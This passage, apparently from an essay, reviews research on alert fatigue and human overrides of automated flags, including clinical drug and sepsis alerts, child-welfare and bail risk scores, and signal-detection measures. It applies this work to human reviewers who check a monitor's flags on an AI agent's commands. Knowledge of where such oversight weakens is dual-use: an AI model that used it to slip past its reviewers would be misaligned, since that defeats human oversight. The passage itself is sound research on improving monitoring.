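*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how such tiers worked in clinics run by Partners HealthCare in Boston. For the few most dangerous drug pairs, clinicians had to give up one of the drugs. For the middle tier, they could keep both if they gave a reason. Alerts in the lowest tier appeared as a note on the screen and needed no response. Of 16,603 alerts in a year, 73 were in the top tier, 3,770 in the middle and 12,760 in the lowest, so more than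 three-quarters did not interrupt the clinician.

Clinicians accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% of 39,474 at the hospital without them. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the software at the hospital with tiers gave clinicians no choice but to accept those. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer comparison, and their acceptance rates were also 29% and 10%.

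Tiering showed clinicians which alerts were serious, but it also changed what they had to do and spared them most of the interruptions. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the comparison, attributes the better response to fewer interruptions and less alert fatigue. The two hospitals may also have differed in ways unrelated to their alerts.

At the hospital without tiers, the software displayed severe alerts the same way as all the others, but clinicians still accepted 34% of the most severe alerts and only 10% of the moderate ones. They evidently recognised many of the dangerous combinations themselves. Either the larger possible harm influenced them or the most severe alerts were more often right, but we can't tell which from the data.

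In other settings, severity has made little difference. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* summarises outpatient research in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts.

Yoo and colleagues compared override rates by how ill the patient was, rather than by how dangerous the drugs were, in an emergency department in Seoul. The department graded patients from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The share of alerts that doctors overrode rose steadily from 57.1% for grade 1 patients to 68.6% for grade 5 patients. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of alert, the type of drug, the patient's complaint, and the doctor's rank and specialty.

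This is some of the best field evidence that stakes matter, but the effect is modest, since doctors still overrode most alerts for their sickest patients. Yoo and colleagues didn't check which alerts were right. Dose alerts may be correct more often when the patient is very ill, so doctors who responded only to the quality of the alerts could produce the same figures.

### Telling fatigue from good judgment

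Two very different reviewers could both have an override rate of 92%. Suppose one reads all 218 flags in the earlier example, dismisses the 200 false alarms and stops the 18 harmful actions. The other has given up reading and stops 18 actions at random, including only one or two of the harmful ones. Both have dismissed 200 flags, so we can detect the second reviewer's alert fatigue only by looking separately at the flags that were right.

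Researchers have rarely checked whether overrides are appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review stated how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a substantial, lasting fall from people's initial rate of appropriate responses that other influences can't explain. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

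They also suggest a way to look for fatigue in existing data. A tired clinician should dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates, so the most relevant kind will have the most wrong dismissals. The kidney and allergy alerts fit this pattern. According to Ray and colleagues, the interaction alerts in the outpatient study don't, because they had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Clinicians may have underrated the danger of interactions in particular, and clearer information about severity would help with that more than fewer alerts would.

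Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two possible causes of fatigue: overload, where clinicians face too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The researchers followed 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received 326,203 drug alerts and almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

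Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and late in the season many patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere.

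When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of the repeats. For drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. These results don't look like simple weariness. A clinician who has already rejected a reminder for a patient learns little from seeing it again, so ignoring the repeat can be sensible.

The evidence against desensitisation is thinner, because it rests on six reminders and 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues could not judge which of more than a million alerts were right, so the extra reminders at a busy visit may have been less useful, or clinicians may have missed useful ones.

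A stricter test keeps one alert the same and changes the others around it. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test, using an alert that appeared when a patient screened positive for depression. The researchers analysed how clinicians' use of it changed when the health system introduced competing alerts. Adherence was strongly associated with the number of alerts of all kinds that the clinician had received over the past quarter, and the researchers recommend tracking that number as a measure of fatigue.

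The depression alert's trigger didn't change, so its quality can't explain this result, but the quality of the other alerts might. Clinicians who have seen hundreds of useless alerts may reasonably, though wrongly, assume that the next one is useless too. For an organisation, the practical result is the same as fatigue, because poor flags from one monitor can reduce attention to good flags from another.

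If too many alerts cause the problem, removing some should help. In January 2014 the Bayview hospital switched off interaction alerts of intermediate severity, expecting to eliminate about three-quarters of all interaction alerts. The table covers orders that triggered a single alert, so it is clear which alert the prescriber was responding to.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
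|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Prescribers accepted a slightly larger share of interaction alerts, but they paid no more attention to duplicate-drug alerts and accepted fewer allergy alerts. Even the small increase may not be real, because the "before" figure mixes intermediate and severe alerts, and prescribers may have accepted severe ones just as often all along. They still accepted severe alerts least often, at 3.9%. That supports the claim that prescribers won't follow poor alerts just because they are categorized as severe, although prescribers at Bayview had to click for details before they could see the category.

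Two explanations remain for the failure to recover. Prescribers may have learned to distrust alerts and needed more than five months to regain trust, or the remaining alerts may have been nearly as poor as those the hospital removed. A doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described a situation that neither explanation covers: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

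### Sepsis warnings that learn from data

Machine learning models can also produce poor flags, though they might be expected to do better than fixed rules. The best-known medical test case is predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. The company Epic supplies many hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of it. An independent evaluation, cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), found that the model caught 33% of cases and that 12% of its warnings were right. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

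Those two figures don't show that staff responses matched the quality of the alerts, because they come from different evaluations and acknowledging an alert doesn't mean agreeing with it. Staff could have acknowledged 13% of the alerts while missing most of the patients who had sepsis.

A newer version of the model has the same problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis when each hospital stay was counted once, but only about 4% of warnings were correct when each prediction was counted separately. That is roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The model recalculates its scores throughout a stay, so one patient can produce many false alerts. A hospital that relies on the 14.5% figure may therefore be surprised by how little its nurses trust the alerts.

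A correct flag can also come too late to be useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's original model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when evaluators used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions. A doctor who dismisses an accurate warning because treatment has already begun is still responding to its quality. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), many trainee doctors described sepsis alerts as disruptive and unhelpful.

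Johns Hopkins developed another system, TREWS, with continuing advice from nurses and intensive care doctors. In research covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours than when they left them unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so some of that difference may reflect differences between the patients rather than the effect of responding. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) concludes that the benefit may depend heavily on how promptly clinicians confirm and respond to an alert, which depends on who receives it and what they are expected to do next.

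### Different responses to the same flag

Differences between reviewers suggest that the quality of flags doesn't fully explain overrides. In the New York health centres, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%. After adjusting for differences in their patients and alerts, Ancker and colleagues estimated that nurse practitioners were 4.6 times as likely as physicians to accept an alert (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 12.1). The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology.

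In Seoul, doctors in residency training overrode 64.2% of alerts, compared with 55.9% for senior faculty, even though junior clinicians may find it harder to defend a decision to ignore a warning. Neither study recorded whom the clinicians answered to, so neither can show whether accountability explains the differences.

In a survey by Van De Sijpe and colleagues, doctors in Leuven disagreed even about the alert for combining two blood thinners, which made up half of the very severe alerts they received. Fifty-six called it one of the least useful alerts, and 53 called it one of the most useful. Both groups could be right about how rarely it identifies a patient who is taking both drugs and still disagree about its usefulness. The quality of a flag determines the chance of harm, but a doctor must also decide how many needless interruptions to accept to prevent one serious bleed.

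## Do higher stakes change trust, or only the cost of being wrong?

If reviewers dismiss more flags when a case is serious, they may trust the monitor less in such cases. Or they may trust it just as much but dismiss more flags because a needless stop would waste more, such as a week of computing.

If the reviewers distrust the monitor, the organisation could show them how often its serious flags have been right. That would not help reviewers who already know the figure and are worried about needless stops. They would need a less disruptive way to stop, such as a pause that loses no work. If they have correctly weighed the disruption a stop would cause, their decisions do not need correcting.

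### Two numbers from the same decisions

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, provides separate measures of telling cases apart and of leaning towards one answer. Both come from the same two rates. For a reviewer, the hit rate is the share of harmful actions they stop, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they stop. (These are the reviewer's false alarms, not the monitor's.) Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, written c, are

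d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who stops harmful and harmless actions equally often has a d′ of zero. c is positive when the reviewer leans towards letting actions run and negative when they lean towards stopping them.

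In the earlier example, a reviewer who read the logs stopped 15 of 18 harmful flagged actions (83%) and 40 of 200 harmless ones (20%). The z values are 0.97 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.06. Suppose S is initially 4 and H is 50, and the stakes then rise in one of two ways.

| | Harmful actions stopped, of 18 | Harmless actions stopped, of 200 | Flags dismissed, of 218 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
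| At first (S = 4, H = 50) | 15 | 40 | 163 | 1.81 | −0.06 |
| Stopping costs more (S = 10, H = 50) | 12 | 17 | 189 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| Both costs rise tenfold (S = 40, H = 500) | 17 | 12 | 189 | 3.15 | −0.02 |

When only S rises, the reviewer reads the logs as before but wants stronger evidence before stopping anything, so only c changes. This is sensible because, at the new costs, the old pattern of decisions would lose 550 and the new one loses 470. When both costs rise tenfold, the threshold stays at 7.4%, but the reviewer has more reason to study each log and gets better at recognising harm, so d′ rises and c hardly changes.

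The override rate rises from 75% to 87% whether the reviewer now misses twice as many harmful actions as before or a third as many. A manager who saw only that rate couldn't tell which had happened.

### Where distrust would show

Distrust is harder to isolate because it also shifts c. A reviewer who thinks a flag is less reliable will want more evidence before acting on it, and so will a reviewer for whom stopping now has worse consequences.

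Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, offer a way out, which is to compare decisions about flagged cases with decisions about unflagged ones. Let β be the strength of evidence that justifies stopping, meaning how many times more common a finding must be among harmful actions than among harmless ones. (The logarithm of β equals c × d′.) The best value is

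β = (S / H) × the odds against harm, given the flag or its absence.

In the running example, the odds against harm are 499 to 1 before anyone sees the monitor's result. The monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, so a flag divides those odds by 45 and no flag multiplies them by 9.8.

| | β for a flagged action | β for an unflagged action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 4, H = 50, reviewer judges the monitor correctly | 0.9 | 391 | 441 |
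| S = 10, H = 50, reviewer judges the monitor correctly | 2.2 | 978 | 441 |
| S = 4, H = 50, reviewer thinks it flags 5% of harmless actions | 2.2 | 379 | 171 |

The last two reviewers treat flagged actions identically, although one is responding to a cost and the other trusts the monitor too little. They differ only on unflagged actions. A higher cost of stopping raises both values of β by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 441, whereas distrust shrinks it. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by the logarithm of this ratio, and they point out that its best value depends on the monitor's accuracy and not on the costs.

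*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports an experiment with an alarm system in which people who had trusted the system more during training later relied more on its "let pass" signals (a correlation of 0.31). Their trust didn't predict how often they complied with its alarms. This suggests paying attention to how reviewers handle unflagged cases, because an organisation that counts only dismissed flags could miss a loss of trust.

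Real reviewers won't match the values in the table. Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments in which people adjusted their criterion to base rates and payoffs, but by too little, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". People also gave valid aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance with a diagnostic aid again fell short of the best possible. A reviewer who underuses a good monitor in a serious case may underuse it just as much in a trivial one, so showing that stakes reduce trust requires comparing the two.

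### An engine, a car and a reactor

Skitka ran three scenario experiments that come close to such a comparison. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and students chose which to follow. They knew the stated reliability of each source, which varied from one choice to the next, as did the risk.

Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. After a loud bang and a smell of smoke, the computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students had to shut one down. Each made 18 choices, which varied in how often the computer and the gauges were right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

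The distance to the airport had no main effect on which source the students followed (F < 0.01). Most students chose the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. Some students consistently favoured the computer or the gauges, but these preferences cancelled out.

The students didn't rely more on the gauges when the risk was high. As in the experiments by Filiz and colleagues, risk shouldn't have affected their choice, because shutting down the wrong engine was equally disastrous whichever source had recommended it. The experiment is therefore a good test of distrust, since the consequences of an error could not have explained a shift towards the gauges.

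In the other two experiments, one mistake had worse consequences than the other. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home late at night when the car's computer and its gauges gave conflicting readings about whether the engine was overheating. For half of the students, only the computer showed a problem, and for the rest, only the gauges did. If they stopped, they would be either in a safe, familiar neighbourhood or in a part of town known to be unsafe. Driving on risked the same damage in both places.

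In the safe neighbourhood, students tended to stop even when the warning came from the less reliable source. In the unsafe neighbourhood, where stopping was more dangerous, they obeyed fewer warnings and showed no systematic preference for stopping or driving on.

In the last experiment, 61 students supervised a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor was overheating. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. This time the risk came from ignoring a correct warning, which would release radioactivity in one version and endanger nobody's health in the other. Students leaned towards shutting down in both versions, but much more strongly when radioactivity could escape.

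These results fit the cost threshold. Students were less willing to act on a warning when stopping had worse consequences, and more willing when carrying on did. They also treated the computer and the gauges alike. Skitka's averages for the reactor imply that students followed a warning from the computer in 68% of choices and one from the gauges in 69%. If danger had made students distrust computers, they would have shifted towards the gauges whichever source gave the warning. The reactor experiment found no such shift (F < 1), and Skitka reports none for the car.

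Skitka calls the preference for stopping the car or the reactor an "action bias" because students sometimes followed the less reliable source. But following that source can be right when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time warns of overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If overheating had a 50% chance beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance is now 31%. Shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring a real overheating would be more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, and a release of radioactivity is surely that much worse than a few hours without power. "Action bias" better describes the students' leaning towards a shutdown when ignoring the warning threatened nobody's health, though they may have assumed that an overheated reactor would be expensive anyway.

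All three experiments used imaginary dangers. They also printed each source's reliability next to the choice, which real reviewers seldom see.

### When the alternative is a person

Filiz and colleagues also told students the odds, but more of the students rejected the better algorithm when the consequences were serious. One difference is that these students could choose a human expert instead, while Skitka's could turn only to another instrument. People facing a serious decision may want a person involved even if they trust the machine just as much.

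For *In Automation We Trust?*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy. A computerised map of past bombings favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more (standardised coefficient 0.23, p = 0.004), but they didn't trust the map any less.

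After the task, the researchers measured how risky each student had found it, instead of varying the risk itself. Students who found the officer convincing may have come away thinking the route was more dangerous. An earlier convoy experiment by Lyons and Stokes did vary the risk, and found that people relied more on the automated tool when the risk was high. Pearson and colleagues doubt that result because the experiment had only 40 participants and the human adviser's recommendations may have been inconsistent. Neither experiment found that danger made people distrust the automated tool.

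The procedure may also explain part of the difference. The students in Skitka's study made a series of choices in which only the percentages and the risk changed, which encourages people to compare percentages. Those in Filiz and colleagues' study chose once, after reading about a single service.

If a human alternative does explain the difference, high stakes should affect reviewers most when a person contradicts the monitor, for example when a user insists that a flagged deletion is fine. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2002 mid-air collision in which the planes' automated systems told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend as well, and the planes collided. One accident can't show that danger made the pilot prefer a human voice, but it shows how serious the consequences of that preference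 can be.

A driving study appears to support the distrust view more directly, but it can't separate the effect of failure being more likely from the effect of failure being more serious. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car. In the high-risk drive, participants reported less trust, took over the controls more often and watched the road more. That drive always came second, and it combined heavy rain and a threatened loss of pay with a car that swerved towards the lane marking four times. Drivers who see the car swerve have reason to trust it less, even if a crash would be no worse, because it may be driving badly. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk, and they may be right.

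### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A change in c can also go unnoticed if accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had only the tools.

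Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their c was lower than that of people working alone by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. People who had only the tools did not differ significantly from those working alone. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but no difference in c, so expertise didn't prevent the shift.

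With a lower c, people miss fewer real themes and accept more false ones. Those mistakes matter equally in a word puzzle, but they would have very different consequences for a reviewer of flags. Benk and Miller didn't vary the stakes, so their result is mainly a warning about method. Machine advice alone can change c, so an experimenter who introduced a monitor and raised the stakes at the same time could mistake one effect for the other. Each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, too few to estimate one person's d′ precisely.

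Johnson's experiment with the invented bone disease did vary the stakes, and its results can be read in a similar way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies d′ and c to decisions about an AI's advice, where good performance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Johnson recorded whether participants switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own earlier diagnosis. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, the median participant switched in 61% of cases at low stakes and 67% at high stakes. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, the figures were 58% and 67%.

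At high stakes, participants seem to have accepted more of both kinds of advice without getting better at telling them apart. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.51 and p = 0.054), so the pattern may be chance. But no simple account predicts it. Both kinds of mistake had become more serious, so participants had no clear reason to accept more advice or less, and those who distrusted the AI would have accepted less. Johnson suggests that participants under pressure were unsure of their own judgment and may have let the AI share the responsibility.

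### Varying the costs and the source separately

No experiment described so far independently varies the severity of the harm, the losses from stopping and the source of the flag, though one that did could settle the question.

Reviewers would judge an AI agent's commands and could open a log for each one. A quarter of the commands would be harmful, far more than in practice, because otherwise reviewers would see too few harmful commands for the study to measure anything. The flags would mark 80% of the harmful commands and 20% of the harmless ones, so 57% of flagged commands would be harmful, compared with 8% of unflagged ones. Half the reviewers would be told that the flags came from a monitor, and half that they came from an experienced colleague. Both groups would see the same flags and the same record of accuracy.

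The reviewers would lose real money for mistakes. S and H would each be either 1 or 4 units, which gives four combinations.

| What rises from 1 to 4 | Threshold for stopping | If only costs matter | If high stakes also reduce trust in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | Starting point | Starting point |
| H | 20% | More stops, flagged and unflagged | The monitor's flags also lose influence compared with the colleague's |
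| S | 80% | Fewer stops, flagged and unflagged | The monitor's flags also lose influence compared with the colleague's |
| Both | 50% | No change in c | Reviewers treat the monitor's flagged and unflagged commands more alike |

Raising the stakes of both errors together is the most informative change because, as in the plane scenario, the threshold stays at 50%, so the stakes alone give reviewers no reason to favor either decision more than before. If the monitor's flags lost influence and the colleague's did not, reviewers would be showing distrust of machines. If flags from both sources lost influence equally, reviewers would be trusting all advice less. If the monitor's flags kept their influence while the colleague's gained some, the appeal of a human adviser would explain what Filiz and colleagues found.

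The experiment would also need a group that saw no flags, because higher stakes may improve accuracy even without automated advice. In the version of Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz that stated the payment rule only once, money raised accuracy from 10% to 17% among people who could ask the AI and from 28% to 33% among people who couldn't. Some of the first group's improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with how they regarded the AI. In the version with reminders, money helped only the people who could ask the AI.

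A simpler measure would be to ask reviewers, before they decide, how likely they think the command is to be harmful. If flags of some type are right 8% of the time, a reviewer who puts the chance at 1% and dismisses the flag either distrusts the monitor or has seen something reassuring in the log. One who puts it at 8% and still dismisses the flag believes the monitor but thinks an 8% chance of harm doesn't justify stopping the command.

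## Are overrides in serious cases usually right?

A reviewer who dismisses a serious flag may know something the monitor missed, or may be wrong. Organisations need to know which is more common before they decide how easily reviewers can dismiss flags. Making dismissal harder wastes good judgment if reviewers mostly dismiss false alarms, but leaving it easy could let harm through if they often dismiss correct flags.

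Counting how many overrides were right doesn't settle this, because a few wrong ones can cost more than all the others save.

### How 98% can be too low

Suppose a reviewer goes through the 218 flags in the earlier example, of which 200 are false alarms and 18 mark harmful actions. The reviewer dismisses 150 of the false alarms and 3 of the correct flags, and stops the actions behind the other 65 flags. About 98% of the 153 dismissals are right.

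Compared with stopping every flagged action, each correct dismissal saves S and each wrong one costs H.

| S | H | Saved by 150 correct dismissals | Lost through 3 wrong ones | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 300 | −150 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |

With S = 1 and H = 50, the organisation does no better or worse than if the reviewer had stopped everything. If H doubles, the reviewer does net harm even though they are still right 98% of the time. In the last row the reviewer is clearly worth having, since their mistakes cause a total loss of 650, compared with 900 for dismissing every flag.

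Dismissing flags does better than stopping every flagged action only when the share of dismissals that are wrong is below S/(S + H), the same threshold that applies to a single action. With S = 1, a reviewer's dismissals must be right more than 98.0% of the time when H is 50, 99.0% when H is 100 and 99.8% when H is 500.

A reviewer who dismissed flags at random would be right 92% of the time, because 92% of the flags are false alarms. The reviewer in the example did better than chance, dismissing 75% of the false alarms and only 17% of the correct flags. At H = 100, they dismiss flags too readily and might do better by dismissing only the clearest false alarms. A net loss therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer can't tell false alarms from correct flags.

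### The outcome nobody sees

The example assumes that we know which flags were right, but when a reviewer stops an action, we can't observe what it would have done. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call this the selective labels problem, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For instance, a judge may detain some defendants whom an algorithm would have released. Researchers comparing the two can't observe how those defendants would have behaved if released.

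Researchers have found several ways around this. Some ask experts to read the records and judge each override. Others study places where cases are assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, so differences in results come from the people rather than the cases. Occasionally a tool breaks, and researchers can later work out which scores were wrong and how people responded to them.

### Dose alerts in two hospital studies

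*Medication Errors and Patient Safety* (2021) used expert review to assess overrides of drug-dose alerts that the software classed as major. The researchers judged 738 of 1,087 overrides (68%) inappropriate. They also interviewed ten consultant physicians about why doctors override alerts, and concluded that doctors relied on their own knowledge and on drug databases, expected pharmacists to check the order, and were tired of alerts.

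The researchers then looked for medication errors in a sample of the overrides. They found 7 among 283 inappropriate overrides and none among 92 appropriate ones. This difference may be due to chance, since seven errors falling at random among the 375 overrides would all land in the inappropriate group about 14% of the time. No error followed 276 of the 283 overrides judged inappropriate.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about a similar kind of alert. Clinicians in a Boston hospital's intensive care units overrode 93% of the alerts for unusually high doses. A pharmacist and a research assistant separately assessed 1,418 overrides using criteria that specialists had agreed on in advance, and judged 88.8% of them appropriate.

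The alerts may explain much of the gap. The Boston software raised an alert whenever a dose was at least 5% above the maximum in a general drug reference, which nobody had adapted for intensive care. About 30% of the overrides concerned continuous infusions, and clinicians were right to override nearly all of those, often because the dose followed the hospital's own guidelines. All 262 overrides for insulin infusions were appropriate. The studies also used different criteria, so neither percentage applies to "serious" alerts in general. Nanji and colleagues found an even wider range across alert types within one hospital.

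Wong and colleagues also searched patients' charts for harm that the drug might have caused, using reviewers who didn't know whether the override had been appropriate. They report harm in 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones, and conclude that inappropriate overrides carry four times the risk. But these rates count only orders that reached the patient, and the higher rate comes from a single event among 20 orders. The article gives p < 0.001 for the difference, which a single event can't support. If the 11 harmful events were spread at random across all 811 orders that reached patients, at least one would fall among those 20 about a quarter of the time.

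Of 159 inappropriate orders, only 20 reached a patient. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers noticed the rest in time. A hospital could therefore see very little harm after overrides even if many of them were mistakes. But when a command runs as soon as a reviewer approves it, no one else has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

Wrong overrides also occur in serious cases. In the primary care practices covered by *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 28.5% of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and 21.5% put them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

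### When the tool was wrong

Expert reviewers judge for themselves which alerts were right, but a fault in a child-welfare tool gave researchers a more objective test. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. Since August 2016, software has scored most reports from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of being placed outside the home, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

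For more than a year, some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores workers should have seen.

When a case was displayed as mandatory, workers sent it for investigation 66% of the time. When it carried that label only because of the fault, they sent it 57% of the time. So they dismissed wrong flags more often than flags in general, but still followed most of the wrong ones.

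Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been good, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

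The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the software, but they could hear the caller's account and open the family's records, which still showed the history that the software had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a main reason for the result. They also point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and that people trained with the score might rely on it more.

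Workers could easily correct this kind of mistake because the right information was a few clicks away. If software reads the records correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, workers won't find a contradiction just by opening the same records. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, although that score is only a prediction.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in another county with a randomised experiment on 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that a child would enter foster care. They were free to ignore it. The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

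Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although these teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. They investigated different families and seem to have chosen better. Investigators, who weren't normally told the score, found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score and in 6% when it had not.

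The score summarised a family's history, while the workers also had the new allegation. When they had the score, workers more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers also considered whether another visit would help, which the score didn't measure. A child at high risk may gain little from one more investigation. Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where workers recorded uncertainty in their notes.

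The researchers estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, and that forcing them to investigate every high-scoring child would not have helped. These estimates depend on statistical modelling because the law didn't allow the experiment to include a group of families whose cases software decided. But the drop in injuries comes from the experiment itself, and it's among the best evidence that people can use a serious warning well without obeying it.

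### Judges against a risk score

The evidence least favorable to overrides comes from bail hearings in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it. They released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

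A judge might override the tool because they are more lenient than its designers, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the tool had picked the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the tool does but is more lenient would match it exactly. Like d′, this comparison measures how well someone tells cases apart, regardless of how lenient or strict they are.

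The remaining cases are defendants whom the tool would have released but the judge detained. The shift mostly determined which judge heard a case, so judges working at similar times saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, which shows how that whole group would have behaved if released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone in the group had gone free.

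On these estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of people at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The pattern was similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society, with 91% of judges doing worse under that weighting. So the judges weren't giving up accuracy on minor offences to prevent serious ones.

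The other 10% of judges beat the tool. Judges likely to be in that group overrode it no less often than the others, and they had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The main difference seems to be how the judges used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also had a stronger tendency to become harsher after an unrelated violent arrest.

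Extra information therefore helped some judges but misled most. A reviewer may be right to think they know something the monitor doesn't and still make a worse decision.

The exact shares are uncertain. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that 62 judges is a small sample, and the 69% figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The results also combine both kinds of override, so they don't mean that judges were wrong in 90% of the cases where they released someone against the tool's advice.

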